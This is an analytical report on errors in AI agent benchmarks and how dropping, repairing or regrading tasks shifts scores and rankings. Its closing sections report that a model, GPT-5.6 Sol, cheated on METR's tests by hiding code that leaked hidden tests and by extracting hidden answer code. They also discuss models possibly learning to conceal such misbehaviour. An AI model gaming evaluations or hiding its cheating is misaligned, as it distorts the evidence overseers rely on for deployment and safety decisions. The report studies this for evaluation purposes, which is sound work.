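Wang and colleagues also compared nine domains. They conclude that major issues are closely associated with complicated environments and grading.

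| Domain | Tasks audited | Tasks with a major issue |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 3,060 | 13.2% |
| Coding | 5,041 | 14.1% |
| Retrieval | 2,210 | 17.1% |
| Agents and tool use | 3,337 | 20.6% |
| Multimodal | 8,330 | 24.7% |
| Science | 3,233 | 25.7% |
| Professional work | 1,160 | 38.4% |
| Medical | 4,014 | 41.5% |
| Safety | 3,900 | 42.2% |

The low rate for maths fits this conclusion, since most maths tasks need only a question and a numerical answer. The high rate for professional work also fits, since its tasks are complicated. In the safety domain, about half of the issues are in the grading, which often relies on a model judge or a long list of criteria.

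The number of parts in a task does not seem to be the main cause of flaws. Coding tasks can involve whole repositories, containers and hidden tests, yet their flaw rate is less than one point above that of maths. Agent tasks have a lower flaw rate than science and multimodal tasks, many of which are questions with a fixed answer.

A better explanation for part of this pattern is how easy it is to establish the right answer. People can check a calculation or a program by running it, but a medical judgement or a verdict on whether a reply is harmful leaves more room for dispute. This would explain why coding resembles maths and medicine resembles safety.

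Differences in earlier checking also distort the comparison. The auditor flagged 4% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which developers had screened, but 35% of the sampled tasks in SWE-bench-Live, another benchmark built from GitHub issues. Among agent benchmarks, it flagged none of the 114 telecom tasks in τ²-bench and 44 of the 108 tasks in Toolathlon, which tests agents on long tasks with many tools. These gaps are much larger than most gaps between domains.

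A few benchmarks can also dominate a domain's average. The auditor reported major issues in 785 of the 900 tasks in three of the 17 medical benchmarks. Without those three, the medical rate falls from 41.5% to 28.2%. When the auditor reports a major issue in nearly every task in a benchmark, the likely cause is one fault in a shared prompt or grader, or one misunderstanding by the auditor. The 34,285 tasks therefore provide much less evidence than the same number of independent tasks would.

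The audit supports a narrower version of the claim, that a complicated environment adds a kind of flaw that simple questions cannot have. Environment faults were almost absent from maths and science but more common in agent, professional and multimodal tasks. Auditing from files alone misses some of these faults, so the rates for agent and coding tasks are probably too low compared with the rate for maths. Comparing tasks within one benchmark avoids many of these problems. Aggarwal and Hu did this for SWE-bench Verified and found more unfair tests in longer tasks.

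### Dropping the flagged tasks

Public leaderboards often show which tasks each agent passed, so anyone can recalculate the scores without the flagged tasks. When Wang and colleagues did this using the audits with recorded runs, average scores rose by 9.9 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.

On SWE-bench Verified, the leading agent scored 79.2%. Its score rises to 84.1% without the tasks that have major issues, and to 90.8% without those that have minor issues as well. More than half of the increase therefore comes from removing tasks with minor issues, which, by the auditor's definition, a competent developer could solve with some effort.

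Removing tasks with either kind of issue from SWE-bench Verified also changed the rankings. The top three agents kept their places, but one agent rose eight places and another fell eight. The agents originally in fourth and fifteenth place were only 2.6 points apart, so a small change in score could move an agent many places. The agent Warp, originally eleventh, rose to fourth when both kinds of task were removed, but fell to fifteenth when only those with major issues were removed. On Terminal-Bench 2, removing both kinds of task moved agents by up to seven places, although the leader stayed first.

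### Why a higher score does not prove that the flags are right

Dropping any group of tasks that agents usually fail will raise their scores, whether or not those tasks are flawed. If S is an agent's original score, d the share of tasks dropped and q its pass rate on those tasks, then

new score = (S − dq) / (1 − d).

The new score is higher than S whenever q is lower than S. The formula contains nothing about why the agent failed.

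For the leading agent on SWE-bench Verified, the published percentages fit a filtered set of about 400 tasks, so the wider filter must have dropped about 100 of the original 500, or 20%. The agent's score rose from 79.2% to 90.8%, which implies that it passed about 33% of the dropped tasks. The rise alone does not show that those tasks were flawed, because removing 100 sound but hard tasks, of which the agent had solved 33, would also raise its score to 90.8%.

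An auditor that reads recorded runs can see which tasks agents failed, so it might look harder for faults in those tasks or mistake difficulty for a flaw. To test this, Wang and colleagues sorted tasks by whether the agent had passed and whether the auditor had reported a major issue. They then compared audits that used recorded runs with audits that used files alone, where the auditor could not see any results.

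The auditor did more than repeat the agent's results. On most of the benchmarks, the share of tasks that the agent passed and the auditor flagged was at least as large with recorded runs as without them. If the auditor had merely flagged failures, its additional flags should have been on tasks that the agent failed.

This rules out only the most extreme form of the bias. An auditor could flag many passed tasks and still be too quick to flag failed ones. A more direct test would be to give the auditor the same runs with the results hidden, or some of them reversed, and see whether its verdicts changed.

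Human review separately supports the major findings. Reviewers fully agreed with 23 of the 25 major findings they checked from the audit of SWE-bench Verified that used recorded runs, and with 63% of the 30 minor findings they checked from audits that used files alone. The increase from dropping tasks with major issues is therefore easier to defend than the larger increase from the wider filter.

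### What filtering leaves behind

Filtering also shrinks a benchmark, which makes its scores less precise. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* removes 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench for faults such as wrong answer keys and dates that make a request impossible. If an agent passes half the tasks, the standard error of its score is about 7 percentage points with 50 tasks and 10 with 26.

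Wang and colleagues warn that developers could inflate their own scores by choosing which flagged tasks to exclude. They therefore published the evidence for each finding and did not release an official filtered leaderboard.

Removing whole tasks from a benchmark does not correct undeserved passes on the tasks that remain. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the patches, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. As in the earlier studies that added tests, some of the rejected patches may be correct. Still, the drop contrasts with the effect of filtering, which raised another leading agent's score on the same benchmark to about 91%.

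Repairing a task gives more information than removing it, because researchers can see whether agents pass once the flaw is gone. Buchanan and colleagues repaired the 28 Terminal-Bench tasks they considered defective and compared the scores of 19 agents before and after. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking hardly changed. Its Spearman correlation with the original ranking was 0.958, where 1 means the order is identical.

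## How scores moved when benchmarks were repaired or re-scored

Deleting tasks that agents fail raises their scores whether or not the tasks were flawed. If the tasks are repaired instead and the same agents are tested again, they should start to pass where the flaw caused the failure and keep failing where the task was too hard for them. Repair also keeps the number of tasks the same.

Some repairs do not require a new run. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench task in which a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what their other upcoming flights cost. The agent answered $708, the sum of $402 and $306. The grader searched the reply for "1628", a total that includes the cancelled flights. Correcting that number and grading the recorded reply again changes only the grader. A repaired prompt does require a new run, since the agent may act differently after reading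 it, and chance can also change the result. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of tasks in which agents apply written rules, therefore separately tests how errors affect scoring and how they affect an agent's later decisions.

A higher score after a repair does not prove that the repair was right. A rewritten prompt may give away part of the solution, and a loosened grader may accept bad work. People who look for flaws only among failed runs will mostly find flaws that lower scores. If the agents also get more time or faster machines, some of the gain may come from that.

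### ELT-Bench

ELT-Bench tests whether agents can build extract, load and transform (ELT) data pipelines. The agent copies data from sources such as databases and files into a central warehouse, then writes SQL queries to turn it into tables an analyst could use. The 100 tasks require 203 tables in total. The grader compares every column with a reference, and a single wrong column fails the whole table.

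In the original study, the agent program SWE-Agent got 2 of the 203 tables right with Claude Sonnet 3.5. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same program with Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 46 right (22.7%). The researchers thought this was still low, because systems that write SQL queries from plain questions now exceed 81% on a related benchmark.

The agent had produced 660 wrong columns across 81 tasks. For each task, Zanoli and colleagues gave an auditor running Claude Opus 4.5 the specification, the source data, the reference tables and the agent's queries. The auditor tried different queries to reproduce each reference column exactly, and succeeded for 630 of the 660. A matching query shows how the reference column was probably calculated, so a reviewer can then judge whether the task's description called for that calculation.

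A data engineer checked every diagnosis and decided who was at fault. Three annotators repeated this for a random sample of 50 columns, and agreed about 95% of the time on whether to blame the agent or the benchmark. The agent was at fault in 442 columns (67%), mostly because of faulty logic or wrongly joined tables. The other 218 fell into three groups:

- **Correct answers in another form (156 columns):** One column is described as a country's "GNP growth rate". The agent gave 0.0441 for Aruba, while the reference has 4.41, the same rate as a percentage. All 178 values differed by a factor of exactly 100, and the grader rejected them all.
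- **Ambiguous descriptions (32 columns):** One column counts a football team's wins in "the 2010 season", which could mean the season that began in 2010 or the one that ended then.
- **Wrong reference values (30 columns):** One column marks posts by "the most influential user". The reference marks the posts of two users with a reputation of exactly 995, in about 306th place, and ignores a user with more than 87,000.

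The benchmark was at least partly at fault in 67 of the 81 tasks (82.7%). The agent also made errors in 55 of those, so only 12 tasks failed purely because of the benchmark.

### What the ELT-Bench corrections were worth

Zanoli and colleagues treated the three groups differently. They changed the grader to accept equivalent forms (such as "true" for 1 or a fraction for a percentage), allow small rounding differences, and ignore row order unless the task specifies one.

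Zanoli and colleagues had meant to replace the 30 wrong reference columns with the auditor's values. As a check, three engineers wrote their own queries for these columns without seeing the auditor's. On average, any two engineers agreed on only 57.8% of the columns, so no replacement was clearly right, and Zanoli and colleagues deleted all 30. The affected tables kept their other columns, which left the total at 203.

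They did not change the ambiguous prompts, because they think agents should be able to handle ambiguity. This is their least convincing decision, since the agent cannot ask anyone which season is meant and the grader still accepts only one. The description of the growth rate was also unclear, but the new grader accepts both readings of it.

With both corrections, the agent's total rose from 46 tables to 66 (32.5%). The grader changes alone raised it to 61, and the deletions alone raised it to 50. Most of the gain therefore came from crediting correct work, and a small part came from deleting what the agent had failed, which is a weaker method.

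The score of a second agent, a simple program using the same model, rose from 41 tables to 66. The first agent's lead of five tables disappeared, although the two agents did not get all the same tables right.

It is unclear whether these are new runs. Zanoli and colleagues report costs for only two full runs, one per agent, at $343 and $293, which suggests that they regraded the old outputs. But they give two figures for how many of the first agent's 2,202 eligible columns the new grader accepted: 1,728 in one part of the paper and 1,854 in another. Either there was another run, in which case chance may account for some of the gain, or the grader changed between the two counts.

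To check the new grader, three engineers judged 50 columns without knowing either version's verdict. They accepted all 20 of the sampled columns that only the new grader had accepted, and 7 of the 15 that both graders had rejected. Those 15 came from a pool of 474 columns, and the audit had attributed 442 of those failures to the agent. If the sample is typical, about 220 of the 474 were acceptable, so either the audit attributed far too many failures to the agent or the engineers were lenient. A sample of 15 is too small to settle this.

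The audit covered only failures, so its corrections could hardly lower the score. The engineers also checked a sample of 15 columns that had passed both graders and accepted all of them. This makes a large number of undeserved passes unlikely, but even if 18% of the columns that passed were wrong, a sample of 15 would include none of them about one time in twenty.

### ScienceAgentBench

Repairs to ScienceAgentBench had a much smaller effect. Moussa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *D3-Gym*, corrected 12 of its 102 tasks, starting from flaws that BenchGuard had flagged. They changed the instructions for nine tasks and the reference programs or results for the other three. The task that asked for drugs in SMILES notation had a grader that searched for names, so they changed the instruction to ask for names. Rewriting the grader would have been equally valid but would have tested a different skill.

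Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 39 tasks instead of 36 in a program that let it debug its own code, and 46 instead of 45 in Claude Code. GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's Codex solved 46 instead of 44. These gains seem to come from the new instructions alone. Adding the corrected references changed the results by about one more task.

Some results fell. Correcting an error in a reference answer can lower a score because agents that made the same error no longer pass. Tu and colleagues give this explanation for the one fall in their summary of the results, where a specially trained version of Qwen3-8B dropped from 43.1% to 41.2%, a difference of two tasks. But this figure counts the tasks where at least one of three programs ran without errors and saved its output in the right place. That doesn't depend on whether the reference answer is correct, so chance is a better explanation.

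Chance could also account for most of the gains. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of passing each of 20 tasks and always gets the same result on the rest. The number of passes then has a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.25) ≈ 2.2 tasks, and the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 3.2 tasks. A change of one to three tasks is smaller than that.

At least one small gain may come from counting fewer tasks. Qwen3-32B's average over three runs rose from 14.7% to 15.0% on the corrected version, which fits 45 successes both times, first in 306 attempts (102 tasks) and then in 300 (100 tasks). Its best-of-three score on the corrected version is 20.0%, which is impossible with 102 tasks, since 20 successes would be 19.6% and 21 would be 20.6%. The second calculation probably left out two tasks, and the model probably did no better.

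Grading the same runs twice gives clearer evidence that corrections can raise or lower scores. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) did this for simulated robots on eight tasks. Under the corrected grader, successes fell on seven tasks and rose on one. In one of the seven, the robot's gripper never touched the bell it was supposed to touch. The repairs to CVE-Bench described earlier also lowered scores.

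### OSWorld, WebArena and τ-bench

OSWorld's developers spent over 400 hours checking its desktop tasks before releasing it in 2024. Other groups later reported about 300 problems, and a team of about ten people took roughly two months to fix them, according to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025).

To keep scores comparable, the team changed graders where possible and instructions only where necessary. One task asks for double line spacing in a document's first two paragraphs, and the grader now accepts the work whether or not the blank line between them is also double-spaced. Agents had found ways to complete other tasks that the developers had assumed were impossible, for example by installing an extension to change a program's background.

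XLANG Lab tested many agents on the new version, and the best scored 60.8%. But it did not publish matching scores from before the repairs, and it also moved the tests to cloud machines, replaced some websites that blocked agents, and introduced partial credit for some documents. Scores also depend on how many steps an agent may take. The model o3 scored between 9.1% and 23.0% depending on the limit. XLANG Lab compares the 60.8% with a human score of about 72%, which was measured on the original tasks.

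Dong and colleagues re-read runs from the repaired version of OSWorld and found that 17.5% of the recorded failures were still wrong. Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld and found serious errors in about 10% of its tasks. It says differences between reported scores are hard to interpret, partly because changes to the benchmark could have caused them.

WebArena also has a repaired version, WebArena-Verified. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes it as having audited tasks and reference answers, with graders that always give the same verdict on the same evidence. Some of the new graders look for particular network traffic from a browser. This was a problem for *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), which compares a browser agent with one that works through the websites' programming interfaces. The paper kept the revised instructions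 but used WebArena's original graders for many tasks. It also left out some tasks, including all 31 that involve more than one website, leaving 581. Scores from two papers that both use WebArena-Verified may therefore not be comparable.

*J-tau* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of τ-bench, tests two kinds of correction separately. The first is a new scoring rule that counts empty and malformed replies as failures. Applying this rule to the English original substantially lowered the scores of small models such as Qwen3.5-4B. Zhu and colleagues had shown that an agent that does nothing could pass tasks, and this result shows that real models had been passing tasks with empty or malformed replies.

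In the second correction, strong models scored much higher on the repaired tasks than on the originals. The repaired tasks were also translated into Japanese, but that probably does not explain the gain, because scores on unrepaired tasks tended to be lower in Japanese. The translation may even have hidden part of the improvement.

The latest version of the benchmark, τ³-bench, changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) criticises how its maintainers chose the repairs. Two tasks depend on the same ambiguous clause in the airline's policy. The maintainers could have fixed both by clarifying the clause. Instead, they changed the instructions for the simulated customers, which made a workaround correct in one task and incorrect in the other. Each task now has one right answer, but the clause is still ambiguous and could cause the same problem in any new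 task.

### Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench gives the best comparison of the four, because Buchanan and colleagues tested the same agents on the old and new versions. The largest gain was 12 points, or about 11 of the 89 tasks, although the repairs covered 28. So even the agent that gained most must have had the same result as before on many of the repaired tasks.

Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* attributes the flaws to three causes: changes in outside software, limits on time or computing resources that were too tight for valid solutions, and instructions that did not match the tests. In one task, the instructions specified a PostgreSQL query, but the tests checked for output from Spark SQL. The maintainers rewrote the task to use PostgreSQL throughout.

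The Terminal-Bench release post (2026) reports that after these changes at least one agent had solved every task, which is strong evidence that the repaired tasks are possible. The new resource limits are harder to assess. The old time limit was a flaw if a valid solution could not finish within it, but a looser limit also helps agents that are merely slow.

Buchanan and colleagues also found that 28.8% of the tokens agents used in failed attempts at the 28 tasks went to work that proved solvable in the repaired version. Flawed tasks can therefore make an agent look inefficient as well as incapable.

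Users reported many of the flaws. Z.AI, which develops its own models, contributed to the repairs of 11 of the 28 tasks. A developer has an incentive to report flaws that hurt its own models, but the ranking barely changed, which suggests that no developer benefited much. According to the dataset page on Harbor, a platform for running such benchmarks, 26 tasks were changed, not 28, and some changes made cheating harder. Those changes would tend to lower scores.

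For Terminal-Bench 4.0, the maintainers fixed 19 tasks and removed 8, including 2 that the latest models always solved. Removing solved tasks makes a benchmark harder, so scores are hard to interpret without the version number.

| Benchmark | Tasks changed | Agent | Score before | Score after | Same agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELT-Bench | New grader for all; columns deleted in 24 of 100 | SWE-Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.7% | 32.5% | Yes |
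| | | Simple agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.2% | 32.5% | Yes |
| ScienceAgentBench | 12 of 102 (11.8%) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 with debugging | 35.3% | 38.2% | Yes |
| | | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.1% | 45.1% | Yes |
| | | Codex, GPT-5.2 | 43.1% | 45.1% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 28 of 89 (31%) | 19 agents | – | Up to 12 points higher | Yes |
| OSWorld | About 300 fixes | Best agent on new version | – | 60.8% | No |
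| τ-bench, airline | 29 of 50 (58%) | – | – | – | – |
| WebArena | Instructions, answers and graders | – | – | – | – |

### Three time horizons for one model

A scoring rule can change an estimate far more than these repairs did, even if the tasks and the runs stay the same. In June 2026, METR (2026) published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. The result is a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR fits a curve to the passes and fails, which can be written as

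P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the time a person needs, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent program. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

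| Runs that cheated | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest because the estimate depends heavily on the longest tasks. If the model passes most of those, little data remains to show where its success rate falls to half, and the curve has to extend far beyond the length of METR's tasks. Excluding the runs in which the model cheated removed all the data for several long tasks, which explains an upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

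How Sol compares with other models also depends on whether cheating counts as success. Under the usual rule, which doesn't count it, Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If cheating counted as success, Sol's estimate would be far above both.

None of the three rules shows what Sol would have done if it could not cheat. Counting the runs where it cheated as failures assumes that it could not have done the work honestly. Counting them as successes treats finding an answer as equal to producing one. Leaving them out keeps only the tasks where METR detected no cheating, and these may be easier than the rest. Closing the loopholes and running the model again would test this directly. METR thinks that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer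 instructions might reduce cheating.

### Decisions that rest on such estimates

OpenAI has said that it uses benchmark scores in decisions about deployment and safety. Suppose a developer required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above a hypothetical limit of 40 hours. Sol would need them under two of the scoring rules but not under METR's usual one. The developer would have to choose the scoring rule before seeing the results, because otherwise it could pick the one that gives the answer it wants.

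METR avoided this problem by relying on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models, instead of on the time horizon. It concluded that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible and did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. For an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had reported a time horizon of 162 minutes, with an interval of 75 to 350 minutes, alongside its low-risk judgement.

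Using other evidence was reasonable, since different benchmarks are unlikely to have the same flaws. But the other benchmarks may have flawed tasks too, and their scores came from the company whose model was being tested. The trend is even weaker evidence, because one purpose of testing a new model is to see whether it departs from the trend. METR also discloses that OpenAI had to review and approve the post. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

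In 2024, OpenAI was concerned that SWE-bench underestimated its models. The same concern applies to METR's usual rule, which counts Sol's exploits as failures and gives the lowest of the three estimates. The ability to find hidden code and get around a test's rules is relevant to safety, so a cautious developer would check whether its decision still holds under the higher estimates.

METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was obvious enough to detect. It says it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to hide it. Better-hidden cheating would also make the three time horizon estimates look more reliable than they were, because all three rules count undetected cheating as success and the estimates would therefore move closer together.
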